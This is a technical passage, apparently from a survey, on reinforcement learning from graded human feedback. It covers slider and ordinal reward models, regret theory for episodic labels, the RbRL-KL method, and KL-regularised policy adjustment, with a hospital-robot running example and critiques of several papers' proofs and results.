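A person can also grade a comparison, for example by calling one ride "slightly better" or "much better" than another. These grades can constrain distances even if the person makes no mistakes. Suppose the nurse finds ride A slightly better than B, B slightly better than C, and A only slightly better than C. The gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so "much better" must begin at more than twice the smallest gap she calls "slightly better". But like other comparisons, her answers don't show whether any of the three rides was good.

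Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, let people answer with a slider that runs from −1, a strong preference for one trajectory, to 1, a strong preference for the other. They assume that its position is proportional to the difference in return until it reaches an end:

$$s=\frac{R_1-R_2}{\alpha\,\delta}$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest difference that person sees between any two trajectories, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of $\delta$ at which the person moves the slider all the way. If $\delta=10$, a person with $\alpha=0.7$ moves the slider to 0.5 for a difference of 3.5, while a person with $\alpha=1$ moves it to 0.35. The robot estimates $\alpha$ together with the reward, so it can adapt to people who move the slider by different amounts for the same difference.

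The model then adds a normally distributed error and rounds to the nearest mark on the slider. With marks every 0.5, this is a graded comparison with five answers. The thresholds are at differences of ±1.75 and ±5.25 for the first person, and ±2.5 and ±7.5 for the second. They differ between people, but the designers fixed their even spacing in advance.

Wilde and colleagues prove that, if people make no errors, slider answers never leave a larger worst-case error than plain choices between the same pairs. A plain choice only shows which side of a line the reward lies on, whereas a slider position between the ends gives an equation the reward must satisfy. They also report better learning with sliders in a driving simulation and in two user studies with a real robot that served drinks.

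### Learning the thresholds for language models

Developers of language models collect many graded comparisons and have usually set the distances between grades by hand. One method requires the reward of a "significantly better" answer to exceed the other answer's by a margin of 3, with margins of 2, 1 and 0 for weaker preferences. Another multiplies the loss by 3, 2 or 1. A third turns the grades into target probabilities such as 95%, 85%, 75% and 65%.

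*Beyond Binary Preferences* replaces these choices with an ordered logit on the difference between two rewards. Seven possible grades, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", need six thresholds. The most successful version makes the thresholds symmetric around zero, so that swapping the two answers reverses the grade. This leaves three thresholds to learn. Training adjusts them together with the reward model, and a penalty on their squares keeps them from growing without limit.

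The researchers trained three language models on two datasets and tested each on two benchmarks that check whether a reward model scores the better answer higher. The symmetric version beat all three hand-set methods in 7 of the 12 combinations. Its average accuracy over the 12 was 71.1%, against 69.4% for the best hand-set method. Each result comes from a single random seed, and some wins were by only 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points, so this is modest evidence for learned thresholds.

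The evidence is stronger for predicting how much better an answer is. On 448 new comparisons, the symmetric version predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. When the researchers trained a reward model with a hand-set method and fitted the thresholds afterwards, the best result for exact grades was 16.1%. The thresholds therefore need to shape the reward during training. However, the joint model predicted the exact grade for 60.2% of its training data, so much of what it learned about exact grades did not carry over to new comparisons.

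*Beyond Binary Preferences* also reports that its method made 282 ranking errors on one benchmark where ordinary Bradley-Terry training made 433, and that the average reward gap in misranked pairs shrank by 87%, from 3.83 to 0.50. The drop in errors is a real improvement, but the smaller gap may not be, because rewards have no natural unit. Dividing all the Bradley-Terry rewards by 7.6 would shrink the gaps just as much without correcting any rankings, and the method's penalty on the thresholds also keeps rewards small.

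To test what they call systematic shifts, the researchers moved every grade one step up or down at random. Accuracy barely changed, going from 84.3% with the original grades to 84.6%. But the random moves tended to cancel out, and a one-step move never reverses a preference, since "slightly better" can become "about equal" but not "slightly worse". Replacing grades with random ones did more harm, lowering accuracy to 80.4% when a quarter were random and to 75.7% when half were. The researchers didn't test annotators who all exaggerate in the same direction, although learned thresholds should suit that case well because they can adjust to how people use the words.

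## One score per episode: what can be proved about learning

Experiments show that agents can learn from graded behaviour, but not how many grades they need or whether learning can stall. Several theoretical papers address these questions for the case where a person gives one score at the end of each episode. Their results describe how quickly an agent's behaviour improves as grades arrive, unlike R4's theorem, which describes which reward models fit a set of grades.

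### Regret

Let $V^*$ be the average score of the best possible policy, and $V_k$ the average score of the policy the agent uses in episode $k$. The *regret* after $N$ episodes is the total shortfall:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(N)=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big(V^*-V_k\big)$$

Suppose the best policy for the hospital robot would earn an average grade of 1.8, and the robot's current policy earns 1.0. Each ride then adds 0.8 to the regret, and a robot that never improves has a regret of 800 after 1,000 rides. If the regret after $N$ rides is instead $10\sqrt N$, it is 100 after 100 rides and 1,000 after 10,000, so the average shortfall per ride falls from 1 to 0.1. The average shortfall approaches zero whenever regret grows more slowly than $N$. The exact rate still matters in practice, because halving the average shortfall takes four times as many rides if regret grows as $\sqrt N$, and eight times as many if it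 grows as $N^{2/3}$.

The theory is nearly complete for agents that receive a reward at every step. With $H$ steps per episode, $S$ states and $A$ actions, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{H^3SAN}$. *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) achieved this rate for large $N$, removing the logarithmic factors in all earlier bounds.

### Recovering the parts from a total

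Efroni and colleagues' agent sees only a noisy total for each ride. Let $d_k$ list how often the robot took each action in each state on ride $k$, and let $r$ list the hidden rewards. The score is $y_k=d_k\cdot r$ plus noise, and the least-squares estimate of the rewards is

$$\hat r=M^{-1}\sum_k d_k\,y_k,\qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_k d_k d_k^\top$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable. The matrix $M$ also shows how uncertain a prediction is. For a ride with counts $d$, the uncertainty is proportional to $\sqrt{d^\top M^{-1}d}$. Suppose 100 rides have each used the corridor once and the lift once, and $\lambda=1$. This quantity is 0.10 for another such ride but 0.71 for a ride that uses only the corridor, because the scores show only what the corridor and the lift are worth together.

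Efroni and colleagues add a multiple of the uncertainty to each policy's predicted score and choose the policy with the highest sum, following a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty. The robot therefore tries unfamiliar rides that might be better than the ones it knows, and if they aren't, it learns that by trying them.

The regret is at most proportional to $SAH\sqrt N$, ignoring logarithmic factors, but finding the policy with the highest sum is computationally hard. A second algorithm adds random noise to the estimated rewards, with more noise where they are uncertain, and then plans as usual. It is practical to compute, but its regret bound is $(SA)^{3/2}H\sqrt N$, which is ten times larger when there are 100 combinations of state and action.

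Both bounds assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities. If it has to learn them too, the bound is $S^2A^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt N$, provided that $SA\ge H$. *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (2025) reduces the dependence on the number of states from $S^2$ to $S$. Its bound holds even if the rewards change arbitrarily between episodes, as they might if a nurse's standards drift. But regret then compares the agent with the best single policy for the whole period.

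These results depend on the agent knowing which states it visited. Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan (2026), in *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback*, prove that if the agent sees only the episode's total reward, regret can still grow as $\sqrt N$ but must grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

### One good-or-bad label

People rarely give a score that equals a sum of rewards. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, assume only a label, good or bad, for each episode. Every trajectory $\tau$ has a list of known features $\phi(\tau)$, such as its duration and the number of near misses, and the probability of a good label is

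$$P(\text{good}\mid\tau)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot\phi(\tau)}}$$

The agent aims to earn as many good labels as possible. It estimates the weights $w$ by logistic regression and adds a bonus that is larger for trajectories with unfamiliar features. It also estimates the transition probabilities and adds a second bonus for actions it has rarely tried.

The regret again grows as $\sqrt N$, but the part due to learning $w$ contains a new factor, $\sqrt\kappa$. If $p$ is the most extreme probability the model allows, $\kappa=1/(p(1-p))$. So $\sqrt\kappa$ is 3.3 if the nurse's label is at most 90% predictable and 32 if it can be 99.9% predictable. Consistent labels make learning harder here because when a ride nearly always earns a "good", its labels give little information about how good it was.

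This algorithm is also hard to compute. Chatterji and colleagues offer a practical version, but it requires features that add up over the steps and an environment the agent can explore thoroughly. This version follows an exploratory policy in episode $t$ with probability $t^{-1/3}$, so about 150 of the first 1,000 rides are exploratory. Its regret grows as $N^{2/3}$.

### Why the best policy may need a memory

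In an ordinary decision process, the best action depends only on the current state and the time left. When the agent tries to maximise the probability of a good label, the best action can also depend on earlier steps in the episode, even if $w\cdot\phi(\tau)$ is a sum over steps.

Suppose the robot finishes the first half of a ride with a running total of −3 or 3, with equal probability. At the lift, it can wait, which adds 0, or take a shortcut through a busy ward, which adds −3 or 3 with equal probability.

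| Running total at the lift | Chance of "good" after waiting | Chance of "good" after the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7% | 25.1% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 74.9% |

After a bad start, the robot can save the ride only if it takes the shortcut and gets lucky. After a good start, the shortcut can only do harm or add a little. A robot that remembers the first half of the ride earns a good label 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a robot that sees only the lift, whichever option it chooses. The hospital may not want a robot that takes risks among patients to rescue a bad ride, but that behaviour maximises the number of good labels.

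In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem by changing the goal. They use the labels only to infer the hidden rewards, then maximise the expected sum. In the example, waiting and taking the shortcut have the same expected sum, so the robot gains nothing by remembering.

Memory can also matter simply because the grade depends on earlier events. If the nurse's grade depends on whether the robot collected a blood sample on the way, the best route from the lift depends on whether it already has the sample. Adding that fact to the state solves this, but adding every fact that might affect a grade can make the number of states unmanageable.

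### An algorithm for several grades

Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, extend the approach from two labels to $n$ grades. Each grade $i$ has its own list of weights $w_i$, and a softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$P(i\mid\tau)=\frac{e^{w_i\cdot\phi(\tau)}}{\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}e^{w_j\cdot\phi(\tau)}}$$

After each ride, the algorithm fits the weights by *maximum likelihood*, choosing the weights that make the grades so far most probable. This is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss. It then predicts the expected grade of any trajectory, $\hat R(\tau)=\sum_i i\,\hat P(i\mid\tau)$. If the probabilities of bad (0), acceptable (1) and good (2) are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the expected grade is $0\times0.2+1\times0.5+2\times0.3=1.1$.

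Next it adds a bonus for uncertainty. After $m$ rides the bonus is

$$b_m=\frac{4n\,e^{4B}}{\eta\,\lambda_m}\sqrt{\frac{C^2}{2m}\log\frac{4}{\delta}},\qquad \eta=\frac{e^{-4B}}{2},\qquad C=\log n+2B$$

Here $B$ limits the size of the weights, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. The smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the rides' features, $\lambda_m$, measures how varied the rides have been. It is zero if some combination of weights has no effect on any grade so far. The algorithm caps the expected grade plus the bonus at $n-1$, the top of the scale. It then chooses the policy with the highest average result, runs it for one episode, receives a grade and repeats.

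The theorem says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{Reg}(N)\le\frac{16n\,e^{4B}}{\eta\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{NC^2}{2}\log\frac{12N}{\delta}}+4n\sqrt{N\log\frac{18N\log N}{\delta}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the smallest $\lambda_m$ in the whole run.

| Part of the bound | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt N$ | The error after $m$ rides shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$, and these errors add up to at most $2\sqrt N$ |
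| $n$ | Errors in the probabilities matter more when the grades cover a wider range of numbers |
| $e^{4B}$ | A limit on how fast the probabilities change with the weights |
| $1/\eta$ | Grades that are almost certain reveal little about the weights |
| $1/\lambda$ | Similar rides leave some weights poorly determined |
| $C$ | The largest loss a single grade can cause |
| Logarithms | The error estimates have to hold in every episode at once |
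| The second term | The ride that happens may be better or worse than the policy's average |

### How much the theorem guarantees

The algorithm needs the transition probabilities, so the hospital would have to know in advance how patients and beds move through its corridors. It also needs features that capture everything the nurse responds to. If she dislikes the motor's noise and $\phi(\tau)$ doesn't include noise, more grades won't correct the resulting error.

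The exponential constants are a more serious problem. With two grades, $B$ has the same meaning as in the work of Chatterji and colleagues, so the bounds can be compared. For a nurse whose grade is at most 90% predictable, $B=2.2$. The factor $\sqrt\kappa$ is then 3.3, while $e^{4B}/\eta=2e^{8B}$ is about 86 million. Using the fact that probabilities never exceed 1 in the proof would remove the factor $e^{4B}$.

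Even with $\delta=0.05$ and a generous value of 1 for $\lambda_m$, the bonus in this example stays above the top grade for the first $2.7\times10^{19}$ rides. Until then, the cap gives every ride the same optimistic grade, so these grades give the algorithm no way to rank policies. Elahi and colleagues acknowledge that the constants can be large and use a bonus of $10/\sqrt m$ in their experiments.

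The bonus doesn't encourage exploration even after it shrinks, because every ride gets the same one. Efroni's and Chatterji's algorithms give unfamiliar rides a larger bonus. Adding a constant to every ride can't change which policy is best, and the cap only creates ties among rides with high predicted grades.

The assumption about varied rides also fails as stated. Adding the same list of numbers to the weights of every grade leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so no data can determine that part of the weights, and $\lambda_m$ is always zero. Fixing the weights for "bad" at zero would remove this ambiguity, but the theorem uses the smallest $\lambda_m$ from the first episode onwards, and one ride can't determine the weights of two or more features. A robot that settles on a good route will also keep producing similar rides, which lowers $\lambda_m$. Elahi and colleagues suggest adding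 a penalty on large weights in such cases, but the theorem doesn't cover learning with that penalty.

Finally, the proof omits a square. The curvature of the loss limits the *squared* error in the weights, but the proof applies that limit to the error itself. With the square restored, the error shrinks as $m^{-1/4}$, and the same steps give a regret that grows as $N^{3/4}$. This is still slower than $N$, but halving the average shortfall would take 16 times as many rides. The proof therefore doesn't establish a rate of $\sqrt N$ for several grades, though that rate is plausible because Chatterji and colleagues proved it for two.

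### Unordered grades, then evenly spaced ones

The algorithm does not use the order of the grades when it fits the probabilities. Swapping the labels "bad" and "good" throughout the data would swap their weights and leave the fit equally good. The model is therefore more flexible than the ordered logit. It can learn, for example, that a fast ride past a ward is either bad or good but seldom acceptable. It also needs more data, because each grade has its own weights. With seven features and six grades, the model has 42 weights, while an ordered logit would have seven weights and five thresholds.

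The algorithm treats the grades as evenly spaced numbers when it computes the expected grade. As with R4's averages, the spacing can decide which ride ranks higher, but here it is easy to see and change. The fitted probabilities don't depend on the numbers attached to the grades, so the hospital could set "bad" to −10 without collecting new grades or refitting the model. The ride with an expected grade of 1.1 would then drop to −0.9, and the robot would choose a reliably acceptable ride instead. By contrast, White and colleagues' method builds the distances between grades into the reward model during training.

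### The grid-world tests

Finding the best policy with memory is usually impractical, so Elahi and colleagues tested a simpler version that considers only memoryless policies. It uses REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method, which changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb E\Big[\bar R(\tau)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $\bar R$ is the capped sum of the predicted grade and the bonus. This resembles COACH's update, with one predicted score for a whole simulated ride in place of a person's live scores. Below the cap, the constant bonus has no effect on the average direction, just as subtracting $V^\pi(s)$ had none in the derivation of COACH.

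The agent moved on an 8-by-8 grid for 50 steps. It had to collect three coins and reach a goal while avoiding a danger cell. Each move went in the intended direction 91% of the time. The researchers wrote grading rules that gave the lowest grade for ending in the danger cell, raised the grade for each coin collected, and gave the highest grade for collecting every coin and reaching the goal. They fitted the softmax model to these rules and drew the simulated grades from the fitted model. Seven features described each trajectory: the final distances to the goal and the danger cell, whether the agent ended in either, and whether it collected each coin.

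In each episode the algorithm improved the policy on batches of 50 simulated trajectories, then ran it once and received one grade. The simulated trajectories needed no grades, but generating them required the transition probabilities. Elahi and colleagues ran 6,000 episodes 20 times with four grades and 20 times with six, and report that the agent learned an optimal policy. When they replaced 10% or more of the grades with random ones, it learned more slowly.

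These are favourable conditions, because the grades came from the model the algorithm assumes and the features contained everything that affected them. Elahi and colleagues report no results for a competing method, so the tests don't show whether four or six grade levels are better than two. At the 14 grades a minute that people gave for short clips, 6,000 grades would take about seven hours, and whole episodes would take longer.

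Efroni and colleagues warn that policy gradients can need exponentially many samples when good behaviour is hard to find by chance. They conjecture that an exploration bonus would solve this problem, but it would have to favour unfamiliar trajectories, and the bonus discussed here does not.

### Labels on shorter pieces

If a whole episode gets one label, the label may be a foregone conclusion. Du and colleagues therefore divide each episode into $m$ equal segments and study how regret changes with $m$. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extend the analysis to large state spaces, with rewards that are weighted sums of $d$ known features. For good-or-bad labels, they prove that no algorithm can guarantee a regret that grows more slowly than

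$$e^{H r_{\max}/(2m)}\,d\sqrt{Nm}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step. Suppose an episode can earn at most 10. A total of 10 gives a good label with a probability of 99.995%, and a total of 9 with 99.988%, so the labels hardly ever distinguish them. With five segments, the corresponding probabilities for each segment are 88% and 86%, which are much easier to tell apart. The factor $e^{Hr_{\max}/(2m)}\sqrt m$ falls from 148 with one segment to 6.1 with five and 5.2 with ten. More segments than that bring no further gain, because every label adds its own noise.

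If the person instead gives the sum of the rewards in each segment, the best possible regret is about $d\sqrt{HN}$ however many segments there are. Splitting a ride in half gives two scores instead of one, but each covers only half the ride, and these effects cancel out when estimating the total. In Du and colleagues' simulations with 100-step episodes, regret under good-or-bad labels rose sharply as the number of segments fell from 20 to 1, while regret under sums barely changed.

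Liu and colleagues also let the algorithm choose where to cut each episode. Segments of equal length gave the lowest bound, because one long segment can dominate the exponential term. Whether a better algorithm could benefit from unequal segments is an open question.

Neither paper covers scales with several grades, but the explanation suggests that such scales should help. If a boundary between "good" and "excellent" lay at 9.5, a total of 10 would earn "excellent" 62% of the time and a total of 9 only 38% of the time. Several well-placed boundaries could keep grades informative on long rides, where a single boundary produces nearly the same label every time.

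### Beyond weighted features

All these guarantees rely on simple models of the reward, while most practical methods use neural networks. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study much more general reward functions. They describe a problem with $d$ parameters, only two steps and known transitions. An agent that sees a reward at each step needs a number of episodes proportional to $d^2$, but one that sees only the total reward needs a number that grows exponentially with $d$.

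Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm that avoids exponential growth when a limited set of situations covers what all the candidate policies encounter. It chooses the reward model and the estimate of long-run value together, favouring optimistic combinations that fit the scores. They show that the more obvious approach of fitting the reward model first and then exploring optimistically can fail however many episodes it runs, because a wrong reward model can keep the agent in a region where the error never shows up in new scores.

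## Using grades on the policy directly: RbRL-KL

Every method covered after COACH uses grades only to train a model, and the policy learns from the model's predictions. If the model scores a bad ride too highly, the robot may repeat that ride even though the nurse's 0 is still in the data. *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) introduces RbRL-KL, which also uses the grades on the policy directly. It trains White and colleagues' reward model on the graded segments and pushes the policy away from behaviour with low grades, most strongly from behaviour with the lowest grade.

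Wu and colleagues compare this with learning tennis. Missing the ball and hitting it out of bounds both lose the point, but a player treats the miss as the worse mistake. Learning from failures is an older idea. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes a 2016 method by Shiarlis and colleagues that learns from both successful and failed demonstrations and favours behaviour unlike the failures. RbRL-KL extends this idea to several levels of failure.

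### One push for each grade below the best

Let $D_i(\theta)$ be the KL divergence between the trajectories of the current policy and those with grade $i$. The stated aim of RbRL-KL amounts to maximising

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\,\hat r(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\sum_{i=0}^{n-2}\omega_i\,D_i(\theta)$$

The first term is the return that the reward model predicts. The second rewards the policy for differing from every grade except the best. The weights $\omega_i$ are 1 for the worst grade, then 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.06.

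These weights are the method's assumption about the distances between grades, and they depend only on rank. If the nurse adds "dangerous" below "bad", the weight of "bad" falls from 1 to 0.5, even though her opinion of those rides hasn't changed. The balance between the two terms is also arbitrary. Doubling every predicted reward leaves White and colleagues' loss unchanged, because their formula rescales the returns, but it halves the relative strength of the push. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they leave open the question of how to choose the weights.

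To compute the divergence, they summarise each grade's trajectories by a Gaussian (normal) distribution. It has a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how widely the values spread and which of them vary together. For two Gaussians $p$ and $q$ over $d$ numbers, the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\frac12\Big[(\mu_p-\mu_q)^\top\Sigma_q^{-1}(\mu_p-\mu_q)+\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_q^{-1}\Sigma_p)-d+\log\frac{\det\Sigma_q}{\det\Sigma_p}\Big]$$

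The first part measures the distance between the means relative to the spread of $q$, and the other parts measure how much the spreads differ.

### An example with one number

Suppose a single number, the average speed, describes each ride by the hospital robot. Bad rides average 2 metres per second, acceptable rides 1.5 and good rides 1. Speeds have a standard deviation of 0.5 within each grade and under the current policy. If the current policy averages $\mu$ and grade $i$ averages $m_i$, the divergence is simply

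$$D_i=\frac{(\mu-m_i)^2}{2\times0.5^2}=2(\mu-m_i)^2$$

and each weighted term pushes the speed by $4\omega_i(\mu-m_i)$. At 1.2 metres per second, the bad rides contribute −3.2 and the acceptable rides −0.6. Both slow the robot down, as intended.

At 1.9 metres per second, the bad rides contribute −0.4 and the acceptable rides +0.8. The total is positive, so the robot speeds up towards the worst grade. This happens because the push grows with distance, which makes it weakest where the policy most resembles the behaviour it should avoid. Together, the two terms push the robot away from the weighted average of the two mean speeds, about 1.83 metres per second, so a robot below that speed slows down further and one above it speeds up.

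Penalising the second-best grade causes part of the trouble. With three grades, that grade is "acceptable" and has a third of the total weight, so the robot also avoids rides that the nurse was fairly happy with. With six grades, the second-best has only 3% of the weight.

The push also has no natural stopping point. Suppose the reward model predicts a return of $-6(\mu-1)^2$, which correctly peaks at 1 metre per second. Adding the two pushes moves the optimum to 0.17 metres per second, which is far too slow. If the coefficient were below 3 instead of 6, the objective would have no maximum, and only the robot's physical limits would stop the drift.

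Summarising a grade by one Gaussian can also push the robot away from the best speed. If half the bad rides are far too slow, at 0.2 metres per second, and half far too fast, at 1.8, their mean is 1, which is the best speed. A bad ride also consists mostly of ordinary driving, and a summary of the whole ride gives the 20 harmful steps no special weight. *FAR* (2026), a method that helps robots retry after a failure, instead uses as negative examples only the actions after which the estimated value drops sharply.

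### The sign in the printed formula

The paper's printed objective subtracts the divergence terms and is meant to be maximised by gradient ascent, which penalises the policy for differing from the graded behaviour. In the example, this would pull a robot driving at 1.2 metres per second up towards 1.83, with the worst grade pulling hardest. Gradient descent would correct the divergence terms but would also lower the policy's predicted return.

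Wu and colleagues describe the opposite aim in the text, where the loss penalises similarity between the policy and the graded experiences. A related method, from Wu and Cao's *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification*, computes rewards from how much the agent's behaviour differs from earlier failures. The minus sign is therefore probably a misprint, but the sign used in the experiments is uncertain. The public code from White and colleagues covers only the original method and has no divergence term.

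The results also don't show whether RbRL-KL pulls the policy towards bad behaviour. It usually beat the original method, which seems unlikely if it did. But a pull towards earlier trajectories also keeps the policy from changing too fast, and that alone can make training more stable.

### Giving the push a direction

Other work shows that a policy can learn from bad examples if something limits how far they push it away and determines what it should do instead. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, start from a reference policy and remove the rejected actions from it. Suppose that when the robot meets a bed, the reference policy pushes past it 50% of the time, waits 30% and goes around 20%. If the nurse rejects only pushing past, the new target keeps the 3:2 ratio between the other two actions, so the robot should wait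 60% of the time and go around 40%.

When only rejected actions are available, they maximise

$$-\,\mathbb E_{\text{rejected}}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

The first term makes rejected actions less likely, and the second, a reference penalty, keeps the policy close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The derivation implies that $\beta$ should be 1 divided by the share of rejected actions, which is 2 when half are rejected.

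In tests on simulated control tasks, the reference policy proposed four actions in each state, and a learned value function marked the two it scored lowest as rejected. Policies trained on those rejections alone needed a $\beta$ above 1 and learned well with $\beta=2$. Without the penalty, training could quickly collapse. Policies trained only on accepted actions were insensitive to $\beta$.

Rejected actions can be very informative. In a robot-stacking task, copying all the recorded behaviour gave an average reward of 24, and learning only from accepted actions gave 27. Copying everything while avoiding rejected actions gave 77, and combining all three methods gave 93. Abdolmaleki and colleagues built the dataset to make this effect strong, so the gain may be smaller on ordinary data.

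Research on making language models forget unwanted text shows how the strength of the push matters. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, studied the common approach of lowering the probability of that text directly. The push stays about equally strong after the model has forgotten an example, so the model keeps moving away from its starting point and eventually produces gibberish. Their alternative multiplies the push by

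$$\frac{2\rho^\beta}{1+\rho^\beta},\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

where $\beta$ now controls how quickly the push fades. With $\beta=1$, the factor is 1 at the start, 0.18 when the text has become ten times less likely and 0.02 when it has become a hundred times less likely.

RbRL-KL's push instead grows with distance. In the one-number example, the distance from 1.83 would grow exponentially if nothing opposed the push and the update size were proportional to it. Limiting the size of each update would slow this drift but not change its direction.

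Good examples can also supply the missing direction. *Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization* (2026) scores a successful robot trajectory as 1 and a failed one as −1, so the policy moves towards successes and away from failures. RbRL-KL has no term that pulls the policy towards the best grade. Only the reward model steers it towards good rides, and the push was supposed to offset that model's mistakes.

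### Results on six tasks

Wu and colleagues compared RbRL-KL with the original method on six simulated control tasks, using three to six grades and ten runs per setting. RbRL-KL had a higher average return in most settings. It did worse on Finger-spin, in which a simulated finger spins a hinged object, and Quadruped with three grades.

The table gives the averages for Walker and Quadruped. The last column shows each difference divided by its standard error, calculated from the errors Wu and colleagues report. Values between −2 and 2 could easily be due to chance.

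| Task | Grades | Original method | RbRL-KL | Change | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 3 | 633 | 724 | +14% | 1.6 |
| Walker | 4 | 606 | 742 | +22% | 2.0 |
| Walker | 5 | 723 | 754 | +4% | 0.6 |
| Walker | 6 | 798 | 825 | +3% | 0.7 |
| Quadruped | 3 | 454 | 420 | −8% | −0.3 |
| Quadruped | 4 | 308 | 477 | +55% | 1.8 |
| Quadruped | 5 | 228 | 742 | +226% | 7.9 |
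| Quadruped | 6 | 200 | 307 | +54% | 1.2 |

The 226% gain on Quadruped may be wrong, because the paper lists RbRL-KL's result there as 742.05 ± 50.99, exactly the same average and error as for Walker with four grades. Two separate sets of ten runs would almost never agree to the last digit, so one entry is probably a copying error. These are also the only two settings in the table where the difference reaches two standard errors. Wu and colleagues say the learning curves also show a much higher return for Quadruped with five grades, so a large gain there may be real, but its size is uncertain.

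The other differences mostly favour RbRL-KL, which is some evidence of a benefit, but none is convincing alone. The Cheetah results add to the doubt, because in a version of the paper that calls the method RbRL2.0 and covers only three tasks, the new method did worse than the original on Cheetah with four, five and six grades. The new method averaged 206 with six grades in that version, but 304 in the version with six tasks. The six-grade averages for Walker and Quadruped are the same in both versions.

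Tuning the original method may help at least as much as adding divergence terms. Rose and colleagues report that the original method, with six grades, $k=1$ and no divergence terms, had average returns of 931 on Walker, 478 on Quadruped and 413 on Cheetah. RbRL-KL averaged 825, 307 and 304. The comparison is loose because the two studies may differ in other settings and Rose and colleagues don't say how many runs they averaged.

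### Who gave the grades

The grades probably came from simulated raters, although two statements in the paper suggest human raters. Wu and colleagues say they used the tasks' built-in rewards only to evaluate the trained policies, and they list differences between participants' standards as a limitation.

The size of the experiment makes that unlikely. Six tasks, four scales and two methods, with ten runs of each combination, make 480 training runs. White and colleagues used 1,000 simulated grades per run in Walker, which would take a person 71 minutes at the speed they measured. At that rate, 480 runs would need about 570 hours of grading. Rose and colleagues, who belong to the same research group, also used simulated raters.

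The tests are therefore weak evidence of how the push responds to human mistakes. Averaging should limit their effect when a grade contains many rides. If a tenth of the rides called bad were actually good rides at 1 metre per second, the mean speed for "bad" would fall only from 2 to 1.9. But if the nurse had called three rides bad and one of them was actually good, the mean would fall to 1.67, and the robot would be avoiding a speed closer to "acceptable" than to "bad".

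## Adjusting an existing policy to what a person wants: CHOP

RbRL-KL starts with an untrained agent and pushes it away from its own poor behaviour. A hospital is more likely to have a robot that already drives well and to want to change how it drives, for example by having it leave more room around patients. The robot's existing policy is called the *base policy*, and the task is to adjust it without losing what the robot can already do.

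Starting from an existing policy saves a lot of feedback, because the grades only have to show which of several sensible rides people prefer. In *Poutine*, Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) trained a driving model on 94 hours of recorded driving, then adjusted it with ratings for only 479 scenes. People also don't have to stand near a robot that is still learning to steer. But a reward model trained on so few labels is reliable only for behaviour similar to what was labelled, so most methods add a reference penalty to keep the new policy close to the base policy.

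### The objective and its solution

Suppose the robot is choosing a route $a$, the base policy takes it with probability $\pi_0(a)$, and the reward model gives it $r(a)$. The standard objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the base policy:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)-\beta\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

*VeriFine* (2026) uses this objective to adjust a driving model, with another model's score as the reward. To find the best policy, define

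$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_b \pi_0(b)\,e^{r(b)/\beta}$$

Collecting the logarithms in the objective then gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the solution. It multiplies each base probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. When a choice also affects later ones, a long-run value that includes future penalties replaces $r$.

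Because the formula multiplies the base policy's probabilities, a route that the base policy never takes keeps a probability of zero, however good its grade. Adding 3 to every route's reward changes only $Z$, so the overall level of the rewards has no effect on which route the robot takes. This means that if every route past a crowded ward is bad, the robot still has to take one of them.

### How the spacing of grades changes the policy

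Suppose the base policy takes a bad route 60% of the time, an acceptable one 30% and a good one 10%. The table shows the adjusted policy for different numbers assigned to the three grades.

| Values for bad, acceptable and good | $\beta$ | Bad route | Acceptable route | Good route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | – | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
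| 0, 1, 3 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
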